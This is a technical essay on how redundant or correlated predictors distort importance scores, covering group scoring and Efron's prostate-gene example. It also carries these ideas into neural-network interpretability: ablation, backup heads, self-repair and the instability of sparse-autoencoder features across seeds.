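The easiest check is for columns that are copies of each other, even if their units or signs differ. If the analyst subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, a temperature column in Celsius becomes identical to the same column in Fahrenheit. Software can then compare the columns directly, once as they are and once with the sign reversed. Categorical columns need a cross-tabulation instead. In Adult, a widely used census dataset, one column names each person's highest qualification and another codes it as a number. Each qualification has its own number, so the two columns carry the same information.

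Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted column and then computes an ordinary correlation. It is 1 if one column always rises with the other and −1 if it always falls, even along a curve. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained models to sort 3.65 million objects into galaxies, quasars and stars. Three of their columns were an object's apparent radius, the logarithm of that radius, and a "compactness" that is roughly 1 divided by the radius. Every pair has a rank correlation of 1 or −1, and a decision tree can make the same splits with any of the three.

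Rank correlations can still miss a column that several others jointly determine. Let s be the sum of four independent predictors, each with variance 1. Then s has standard deviation 2 and covariance 1 with each predictor, so its correlation with each is 1/2. With ten predictors instead of four, each correlation would be only 0.32. An analyst looking for correlations above 0.8 would miss s, although the other columns determine it completely. The astronomical data contain such a column. In astronomy, a colour is the difference in brightness between two filters, so the colour from the first of five filters to the last is exactly the sum of the four colours between adjacent filters.

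The third check catches these cases. The analyst trains a model to predict each column from all the others and records its R², the share of the column's variance that the model explains on rows not used for training. In the small example, a linear regression gives all five columns an R² of 1, because s is the sum of the other four, a = s − b − c − d, and so on. A forest would score somewhat lower, since it approximates a sum in steps, so it makes sense to run both. The analyst can delete only one of the five columns without losing information. Once s is gone, the R² of each remaining column falls from 1 to 0. It is therefore safer to delete one column at a time and repeat the check.

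Parr and colleagues ran this check on the breast tumour data that Caraker and colleagues later used to study unstable rankings. They used random forests to predict each of the 30 predictors, which describe the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, from the others. Twelve had an R² above 0.9. Mean radius had the highest, at 0.995, and a measure of symmetry had the lowest, at 0.434. Removing nine predictors hardly affected accuracy.

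But a high R² doesn't prove that a column is safe to delete. Two nearly equal readings predict each other almost perfectly, but if the outcome depends on the small difference between them, deleting either one loses that difference. Only refitting the model without the column can show whether it is safe to delete.

### An accurate forest in which nothing seems to matter

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* uses the same tumours to show what redundancy does to permutation scores. A forest of 100 trees classifies 97% of the test tumours correctly. But shuffling any one predictor lowers its accuracy on the training rows by at most 0.012, or about 5 tumours out of 426. On the test rows, the changes look like chance.

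scikit-learn's explanation is that the model can get the same information from a correlated predictor. It can do so because training has already spread the forest's splits over radius, perimeter, area and related columns, not because the fitted forest switches columns when one is shuffled. The trees that rely on the intact columns outvote the others. Accuracy also changes only when a tumour's predicted class changes, so a smaller majority for the right class doesn't affect it.

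The suggested remedy has four steps:

1. Compute the rank correlation ρ of every pair of predictors, and convert it into a distance, 1 − |ρ|.
2. Merge the two closest predictors or clusters, and repeat until everything is in one cluster. Ward's rule, a standard formula, sets the distance between clusters.
3. Choose a distance by eye, here 1, and undo all merges above it.
4. Keep the first column of each cluster and train a new forest.

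The new forest also has an accuracy of 0.97, and shuffling its predictors now visibly lowers that accuracy. The test set has 143 tumours, so each tumour accounts for 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, and this test could easily miss a small loss.

The correlation two clusters need to merge below the cut at a distance of 1 depends on their size. Two single predictors merge at a distance of 1 − |ρ|, so they can end up in the same cluster however weak their correlation. Two tight clusters of five predictors each merge below the cut only if the correlation between them exceeds 0.55, because Ward's rule multiplies the distance by 2.24. *TangledFeatures* (2025) uses a simpler rule that links every pair whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold and treats each connected chain as a cluster. This rule can also group weakly correlated predictors. With a threshold of 0.8, if A and B have a correlation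 of 0.8, and so do B and C, all three land in one cluster, even though the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28.

### Shuffling or removing a whole group

Instead of deleting columns, an analyst can score them together. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data*, extended permutation importance to a group G of predictors:

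group permutation importance of G = error with the columns of G shuffled together − error with the data intact

Shuffling a group together means giving every column in it the same new order, so each row receives a complete set of values from one other row. In the thermometer data, shuffling x1 and x2 together gives both of them the same false reading z′. The prediction becomes w·z′ + (2 − w)·z′ + x3 = 2z′ + x3, and the error becomes 2(z − z′) + noise. The mean squared error rises by 4 × 2 = 8 for any w. Removing both columns and refitting leaves x3 as the only predictor. The new model's error is 2z + noise, which has variance 5, so the mean squared error rises by 4, also for any w.

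| Score for x1 and x2 | w = 2 | w = 1 | w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single permutation scores, added up | 8 | 4 | 9,608 |
| Both shuffled, each in its own order | 8 | 6 | 4,808 |
| Both shuffled together | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Single refitting scores, added up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both removed, model refitted | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the two columns get different random orders, their values no longer match in the shuffled rows, and w affects the result again. Shuffling them together avoids impossible combinations within the group, but combinations with columns outside it can still be unrealistic. To prevent that, Chamma, Thirion and Engemann developed a conditional version that draws the group's new values to fit the rest of the row (*Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, 2023).

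### Why single scores do not add up to the group's score

Gregorutti and colleagues prove that when the best prediction is the group's contribution plus a contribution from the other predictors, the group's permutation importance is twice the variance of its contribution. The variance of a sum includes a covariance term, which belongs to no single member. For the two copies, the full account is

8 = 2w² + 2(2 − w)² + 4w(2 − w)

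The first two terms are the single scores and the third is the covariance term. The covariance term is positive when both coefficients are positive, so the single scores add up to less than the group's score. It is negative when the contributions cancel. In the earlier model x1 − x2 of a pure-noise outcome, each copy scores 2 on its own. Group scoring removes that false finding, because shuffling the copies together changes nothing and the group scores 0.

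The single scores add up to the group's score if its members are independent and each contributes a separate term. Independence alone isn't enough. In the reversing drug model, x·g, the dose and the gene variant are independent and score 2 each, but shuffling both raises the error by only 2, because shuffling either one already removes the whole effect.

In the astronomical data, the three measures of size had permutation scores of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.0007. Shuffling them together gave 0.0021. Sadeghi and Karami measured these as drops in an accuracy score averaged over the three classes. Even 0.0021 may understate the importance of size, because surface brightness, which is partly calculated from the radius, was not shuffled.

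Other shortcuts for turning single scores into a group score also fail. Chamma and colleagues point out that a sum favours large groups, an average makes a group look weak if only a few of its members matter, and a maximum treats the best member as representative of all. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend dividing the joint score by the number of predictors when groups differ in size, so that the smaller of two equally important groups ranks higher. That makes sense for someone who pays for each measurement. With copies, however, the division dilutes the score again. Five copies of the temperature would score 8/5 = 1.6, less than x3's score of 2.

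### When two groups can replace each other

A group score has the same weakness as a single predictor's score if a substitute for the group remains outside it. In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) simulated three groups of ten predictors. The first group carried a signal U, the second was a near-copy of the first, and the third carried an independent signal V. The outcome was 2U + V plus a little noise.

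| Group | Shuffled together | Removed, model refitted | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (U) | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second (U again) | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third (V) | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

The last column shows how much the error falls when a model trained on that group alone replaces a constant guess. Comparing it with the refitting column helps identify substitutes. If a group predicts well alone but refitting without it doesn't raise the error, the other predictors must be able to replace it. The same comparison works for single predictors. In the thermometer data, x1 alone reduces the error from 6 to 2, yet refitting without it doesn't raise the error.

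Group scores also depend on how the model selects predictors. In another simulation by Au and colleagues, three groups influenced the outcome through the same formula but differed in how strongly their members were correlated. In a random forest, the permutation-based scores of the least correlated group were on average less than half those of the most correlated group, whose members the trees used far more often for their first split.

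### Groups in additive models

For an additive model, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, define a score that needs neither shuffling nor refitting. In each training row, add up the terms that belong to the group, take the absolute value, and average over the rows:

importance of G = average over rows of |sum of fj(xj) over the predictors j in G|

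Analysts can define groups after training, and the groups can overlap. In the thermometer data with normal distributions, x1 and x2 together contribute w·z + (2 − w)·z = 2z, so their group scores 1.60 for every w. By this definition, a group's score never exceeds the sum of its members' scores, whereas a group's permutation importance can. The group's score equals that sum when the members' contributions never have opposite signs in the same row.

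The paper uses explainable boosting machines, a widely used kind of additive model built from small boosted trees. In one test, the outcome depended on a column x, and a second column was an exact copy of x. Each column's curve carried half of the signal, and the two columns scored as a group got twice the score of either one. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, in the InterpretML documentation, describes the training that leads to this even split. The algorithm cycles through the predictors, improving one curve at a time in very small steps so that the order of the predictors doesn't matter.

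A linear version shows why small steps divide the signal evenly. Suppose each visit to a predictor captures a fraction η of the signal that is still unexplained. With a total coefficient of 2, x1 gets 2η on its first visit. Then x2 gets 2η(1 − η), and each later visit yields (1 − η)² times as much as the previous visit to the same copy. Adding up all the visits gives

x1: 2/(2 − η)

x2: 2(1 − η)/(2 − η)

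With η = 1, all the weight is on x1. With η = 0.5 the coefficients are 1.33 and 0.67, and with η = 0.04, the default learning rate for regression, they are 1.02 and 0.98.

Current software doesn't guarantee this result. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the default since February 2024 mixes in "greedy" steps, which update the predictor expected to improve the model most instead of the next one in order. Setting `greedy_ratio` to 0 turns them off. In an example from InterpretML's *Group Importances* that uses the Adult data, the two education columns score 0.435 and 0.107, although they carry the same information. The model also treats one as a number and the other as a set of categories. As a group they score 0.515, slightly less than the sum of their separate scores, 0.542.

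Bosschieter and colleagues then used 154 predictors in nine groups to identify a symptom of depression in 1,396 assessments of adolescents. Emotional stability was the best single predictor, but five groups scored higher. The life events and trauma group scored highest, although only five of its predictors were among the 20 best. A model trained on the top three groups predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine, so the substantial scores of the other six don't mean a good model needs them.

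Their second case looks at deaths within 90 days of a hip replacement among 105,336 patients. A group of measures of the patient's neighbourhood, such as income and education levels, was about eight times as important as race, and more important than age and sex combined. Dividing shared signals evenly among columns may exaggerate this contrast. If nine neighbourhood columns and race all carried the same signal equally, the group would get nine tenths of the importance and race one tenth, only because the group has more columns.

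A group can also score low even when it determines the outcome. In one of the paper's simulations, the columns x and z were highly correlated, and the outcome was 1 whenever x exceeded z. The curves for x and z had opposite slopes and nearly cancelled, so the pair scored lower than either column alone, even though removing both would have left nothing to predict from.

### What each repair costs

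| Repair | Accuracy | Meaning of the result | Arbitrary choices | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one per cluster | No loss for exact copies, possible loss otherwise | One column stands for its whole cluster | Threshold, clustering rule, column to keep | No |
| Combine into one column | Can improve on keeping one, but can erase a difference that matters | A mixture that may be hard to name | Grouping, weights | No |
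| Score as a group | Unchanged | Importance of the shared signal, not of its members | Grouping | Yes |
| Leave as is | Unchanged | Reliance on each column, perhaps divided by accident | None added | Yes |

Keeping one column per cluster is harmless when the columns are exact copies, but correlated columns often contain separate information. Suppose the two temperature columns came from two thermometers, each adding its own error of variance 0.25 to z, so that the readings had a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction from both readings has a squared error of 1.44, while the best prediction from one has an error of 1.80, a quarter more. Averaging the readings into one column loses nothing here, because the two thermometers are equally accurate.

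*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a loss in predictive performance from keeping only one predictor per correlated group. The models used 14 measurements to predict whether an AI agent would fail at a programming job. Grouping predictors with correlations above 0.8 gave between five and eight clusters, and the reduced model used only the best predictor from each. On one data set, its AUROC was 0.713, which was 90% of the full model's. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random failure above a random success, so guessing gives 0.5. The full model must have reached about 0.79, which means the reduced model lost about a quarter of the full model's lead over guessing.

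Which column is kept also affects what readers conclude. The scikit-learn example keeps the column in each cluster that comes first in the file, so a report might name radius when it would have named area if the columns were in a different order. *TangledFeatures* avoids relying on a single arbitrary pick by training many forests, each with a randomly drawn member of every cluster, and averaging the scores.

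Combining columns works well when they measure the same thing, but it can erase the signal when the difference between them matters. The average of indoor and outdoor temperature predicts heating costs poorly, because those costs depend on the difference. Principal component analysis, the usual way to choose the weights, maximizes the variance of the combined column without using the outcome. Au and colleagues simulated 50 predictors, five of which determined the outcome. Most of the effect came from columns that had little correlation with the rest. A version of principal component analysis gave its weight to the highly correlated columns, and the plotted response was flat on average although the true response rose. A method that used the outcome came much closer to the true response.

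Deleting or combining predictors requires training a new model, so neither can explain a model already in use. Suppose the deployed thermometer model has w = 1, and the analyst removes x2 and refits. The new model puts a coefficient of 2 on x1, whose permutation importance rises from 2 to 8. That score is correct only for the new model. The new model is also more fragile, because it gets the temperature from a single feed.

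For a deployed model, the analyst can keep both columns and report their score as a group. The individual scores are still useful to an engineer who needs to know what happens if one cable fails, but they need a note that the two columns are copies. If the columns are correlated but not copies, scores adjusted for correlation are another option, though they also depend on choices that the report should state.

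## Importance scores for parts of a neural network

Researchers score the parts of a language model much as analysts score input columns. They remove or replace one part, run the model again without retraining it, and measure how the output changes. Redundant parts can make the scores misleading, just as duplicated columns can. Scores for a network's parts are also harder to interpret because later parts compute new outputs once an earlier part is removed.

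### The parts and the tests

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads the stream and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each position. At the end, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. Researchers also give importance scores to learned features, which are directions in these lists of numbers that a separate program finds after the model is trained.

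Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can calculate a head's direct effect, which is how much its output contributes to a logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the head is removed and all later parts recompute. Removing a head can mean replacing its output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on some other text. Zeros in particular can produce internal states that no real text would, so the result may partly reflect extrapolation.

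Removing a single part of a neural network often does little harm. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on a model with 48 attention heads in which only 17 of the removals substantially lowered output quality. The heads were removed one at a time, so removing the other 31 together could still lower it substantially.

### A part that acts only when another is silent

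A small example, adapted from a toy model in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), shows why. Suppose the right answer's logit is the sum of the outputs of two parts, A and B. Part A outputs 3. Part B takes A's output as input and outputs 3 only if A's output is 0.

| Removed | A writes | B writes | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
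| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either A or B alone leaves the logit unchanged, so both score 0, but removing both eliminates the whole logit. The direct effects are 3 for A and 0 for B, which correctly describes the intact model but doesn't show that B could replace A. A third part, C, that never writes anything would be indistinguishable from B by either measure in the intact model. The two differ only after A is removed, when removing B lowers the logit by 3 and removing C leaves it unchanged.

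Two parts can also mask each other's importance even if neither changes its output when the other is removed. If A and B both always output 3 and the model uses the larger number, removing either one still leaves 3. Input columns can mask each other too, as in the tumour forest that stayed accurate whichever column was shuffled.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that name two people and stop just before saying which one receives something from the other. If John is giving something to Mary, the right next word is "Mary". They measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56.

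Wang and colleagues found three heads that did most of the copying of the right name to the output, and called them name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, expecting this to break the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a large direct effect, and Wang and colleagues labelled the top eight "backup name movers". Four of the eight had already closely resembled name movers, while others had behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

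Their final account of the behaviour included 26 heads, counting the backups. To check that nothing was missing, they removed further sets of heads from both this circuit and the full model and compared the results. Random sets produced no serious discrepancy, but a targeted search found sets for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the full model had ways of doing the task that the 26 heads didn't cover.

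Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which silences random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues then found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of a removal was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

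Part of that 70% came from some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading token, not from any backup. These layers lowered it less once the layer supporting that token was removed.

### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

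Self-repair appeared in several families of models, mostly in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, it more than made up for the loss of a helpful head, so removing that head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of the repair came from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the remaining 14.5 is scaled up by 2%. The new logit is 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect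 on average, but they warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

They also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that partly cancel an earlier part's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and a removal test would measure less than a third of the head's direct effect.

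### A switch or a counterweight

These cancelling neurons raise the question of whether backups switch on, which removing A completely can't answer. The four rows of the table would be the same if B always wrote 3 minus whatever A writes, instead of switching on only when A writes nothing. The two versions of B differ when A is turned down to 1.5. The switch version still writes nothing, so the logit is 1.5, while the gradual version writes 1.5, so the logit stays at 3.

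Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a test of this kind on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value towards the value for the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a sloping straight line. Lines fitted at three settings explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the settings in between, depending on the model. Of the 68 components, 52 contributed more to the verdict as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights, and conclude that self-repair releases an opposition that was already there before anything was removed.

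The result is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, at least within the normal range of the signal. It doesn't show how common counterweights are, because the researchers chose components whose weights were visibly linked to words for truth and falsehood. They also tested the name-mover task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

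Parts of a network also respond to one another when none has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse some of the previous layer's output. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed too. GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on backup heads, was one of the two families without this pattern.

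### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that the share of a part's effect hidden by self-repair depends on the size of the model. Researchers therefore can't use the same correction for every model. The paper compared six Pythia models, which have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. The task was again to supply the right name. In each model, the researchers removed enough of the heads that retrieve the name to take away 0.5 logits of direct effect.

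The heads' direct effect was 0.5 in both the smallest and the largest model. When that effect was lost, the other parts of the smallest model restored about 0.55, so the output ended slightly better than before. In the largest model, about 0.38 remained lost. A removal test would therefore score these heads at about −0.05 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest.

One reason is that the smallest model has more suppression that can be lifted. Certain late heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict, by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. Other heads also compensated less in the larger models. The trend also appeared in a second family of models, but 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the study covers a single task.

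Milder damage also triggers repair. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at low precision, the heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Removing parts together

The obvious remedy is to remove parts jointly, as with groups of input columns. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, did this in small models trained on tasks such as sorting. Removing a set of redundant early components together did 14 times as much damage as the single removals predicted. (If the single losses are tiny, 14 times their size may still be modest.)

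It is hard to know which parts to test together. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the backups appeared only after three particular heads were removed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that even a single replacement test mixes a part's own effect with interactions that depend on the state of other parts. In the name-mover circuit, these interactions hide the importance of some heads and inflate the scores of others.

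Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine removal with its reverse. In the reverse test, they start from a run on altered text, which breaks the behaviour, and restore one part at a time to its output on the original text. If either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring either one brings it back, so this test finds both. It misses parts that work only in combination, which removal does find. It would also miss part B in the table, because B's output in the intact model is zero and restoring a zero changes nothing.

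Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method for such cases. The analyst first names a primary set of parts. The score of any other part u is then

score of u = size of u's removal effect with the primary set gone − size of u's removal effect in the intact model

In the table, with A as the primary set, B has a positive score and C scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that any score that measures each part separately in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their score needs two measurements per candidate, plus two shared ones, instead of a search over all combinations.

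They tested the new score on the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing these heads lowered the logit difference on the test sentences from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so the backups were already somewhat active before the removal. The new score ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that the damage was similar, the new score's figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just picking out heads that respond to any disturbance.

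The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did. They also did better than other heads of the same type, which is a stronger comparison, in five of the eight.

### Where the comparison with duplicated predictors fails

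Two scores of zero don't justify deleting both parts of a network, just as they don't justify deleting both columns, but the reasons for the zeros can differ. In the thermometer model with w = 1, losing the x1 feed raises the error because x2 keeps its values and its coefficient, and only retraining brings the error back down. In a network with a backup head, removing the main head changes the backup's output even without retraining. Removing a part without retraining can therefore give it a score near zero, as refitting without a column does when that column has a copy.

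Unlike copies of a predictor, a head and its backup are also not interchangeable. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a backup can respond to the loss of an earlier head, but not the other way around.

Researchers who remove part of a network can let the later parts respond or hold them at their original outputs, a choice that scores for input columns don't offer. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their intact-model outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop is more direct evidence of repair than a small total effect, because removing an unimportant head would also have little effect.

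### Learned features that change with the seed

Before asking how important a learned feature is, we should ask whether rerunning the analysis would find it again. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a trained language model, which are the lists of numbers the model computes internally. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and rebuilds each list by adding up a few of them. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to a recognisable concept.

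Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the directions for detecting the feature and the directions for writing it back each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). The share was 42% in Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features per autoencoder, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Across nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single run misses features that people could understand.

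This variation comes from the tool, since the language model computes exactly the same thing each time. It is like the variation from rerunning SHAP on one fixed model with different background rows. Retraining the language model with a new seed is a different experiment. Ye retrained the small models this way and found that the agreement between a gradient-based score and the effect of actual removal also varied with the network's seed. On the sorting task, the rank correlation was 0.27 overall but as low as −0.18 for individual seeds.

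Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar directions for writing the feature back. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

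Duplicated predictors are a good comparison here. In the thermometer data, training determines the sum of two coefficients but not how it is divided between them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in nearly the same subspace (a smaller set of dimensions in the model's full space) but point in different directions within it. They reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An importance score for the whole subspace can therefore be sound even when the scores for individual features in it are arbitrary.

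Features become more stable with more training data, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stability. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

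Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. In an older design that penalises the total strength of the active features, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the design explained 83% of the variance in the model's internal numbers, compared with 89% for a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active. To avoid this trade-off, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the numbers almost as well.

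Even a feature with a convincing description should be checked across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, but few of those features reappeared when the seed changed.

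## Whether a useful predictor helps anyone understand the subject

A ranking of predictors can stay the same with every random seed and still be of little use to a scientist who wants to know how a disease works. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) gives an example using the activity of 6,033 genes measured in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. Efron randomly divided the men into two halves, trained a random forest on one half and tested it on the other. It misclassified only one of the 51 men in the test half.

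### Removing the important genes

The forest split on 348 of the genes, which therefore had positive split-gain scores. Efron removed the highest-ranked gene, trained a new forest on the others and counted its errors. He then did the same without the top five genes, the top ten, and so on.

| Top-ranked genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
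| Errors in 51 test cases | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The forest trained without the 348 genes made no errors and used 364 other genes. When Efron removed those too, 712 in all, a forest trained on the remaining 5,321 made one error.

The differences between zero and three errors are probably due to chance, since the original forest most often made two errors when Efron repeated the analysis with other random splits. A model can evidently predict well on these data without the top gene, and even with all 348 removed together. Efron's explanation is that very many genes are weakly correlated with prostate cancer, and that many different combinations of them predict it almost perfectly. This suits a doctor who wants a diagnosis, but it doesn't help a biologist who wants a short list of genes to study. In slides for a talk with the same title, Efron called the forest promising for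 diagnosis but "not so much for scientific understanding".

The top-ranked genes may still have a role in the disease. A tumour can change the activity of hundreds of genes, and a gene that helped start the tumour could be among them, but the forest's scores don't distinguish it from the others.

### Why prediction needs fewer real signals

Efron suspects that prediction is an easier task than attribution, his word for finding out which predictors matter. Using a worse method also adds proportionally less error to prediction than to estimation. With 25 observations from a normal distribution, the sample median estimates the distribution's average with 57% more squared error than the sample mean. When either is used to predict the next observation, the median's squared error is only 2% larger, because most of the error comes from the new observation's own variation, which neither method can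 reduce.

For attribution, Efron considers an idealised gene study. N0 genes have no connection with the disease, and N1 genes differ between sick and healthy people, all by the same amount. The genes vary independently. As the number of useless genes grows,

- accurate prediction requires N1 to grow in proportion to the square root of N0
- attribution requires N1 to grow in proportion to N0 itself.

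The square root comes from adding up weak evidence across genes. A simple rule weights each gene by the difference it showed in training and sums the results for a new patient. The real genes move the sum in the right direction by a total proportional to N1. The useless genes move it up or down at random and largely cancel, leaving noise proportional to √N0. Accuracy therefore depends on N1/√N0.

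Attribution can't pool evidence in this way, because it has to judge each gene separately. Let z be the difference between the sick and healthy groups for one gene, in standard errors. By Bayes' rule,

chance that a gene with score z is real = 1 / (1 + (N0/N1) × f0(z)/f1(z))

where f0 and f1 are the probability densities of z for useless and real genes. Suppose that z averages 0 for useless genes and 2 for real ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A score of 3 is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely for a real gene as for a useless one.

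| Useless genes | Real genes | N1/√N0 | Chance that a gene scoring 3 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 35% |

Prediction is about equally accurate in the first two studies, but a gene that looks promising in the first is almost certainly a false lead in the second.

The argument depends on the real signals being weak. A single gene with a score of 10 would stand out among a million useless ones. Having more patients also makes real genes easier to find, because for a given biological difference, a real gene's average score grows with the square root of the number of patients. Efron presents the model as an example and admits that the general claim is hard to support.

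He also tried methods designed for attribution on the prostate data. He tested each gene separately and estimated the chance that each apparent difference was a false alarm. The estimate was 20% or less for 29 genes. The lasso made 13 errors on the test set, far more than the forest. But when he fitted it to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest also had large differences in the separate tests. The lasso therefore gave a more useful list than the forest despite predicting less accurately, at least as a list of genes strongly associated with the disease.

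### When the signal depends on the date

Efron then repeated the forest analysis, training on the men with the lowest ID numbers and testing on those with the highest instead of splitting them at random. The forest made 12 errors (24%), up from one, and a boosted model made 14.

He suspects that the men joined the study roughly in the order of their numbers and that laboratory methods changed slightly along the way. A random split hides such a change by putting early and late patients in both halves. To show how large the effect can be, he simulated 400 patients who arrived one a day, alternating between treatment and control. Each gene was occasionally more active for 30 days in one of the two groups, with the group chosen at random. A forest had an error rate of 19% when the test patients were chosen at random and 45% when they were the last 80 to arrive, which is close to guessing.

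These temporary signals would get full importance scores on a random test set. An analyst who has dates can guard against this by testing the model on later patients or on patients from another hospital. Efron writes that he would worry about recommending the prostate forest to a friend.

### The argument over the two cultures

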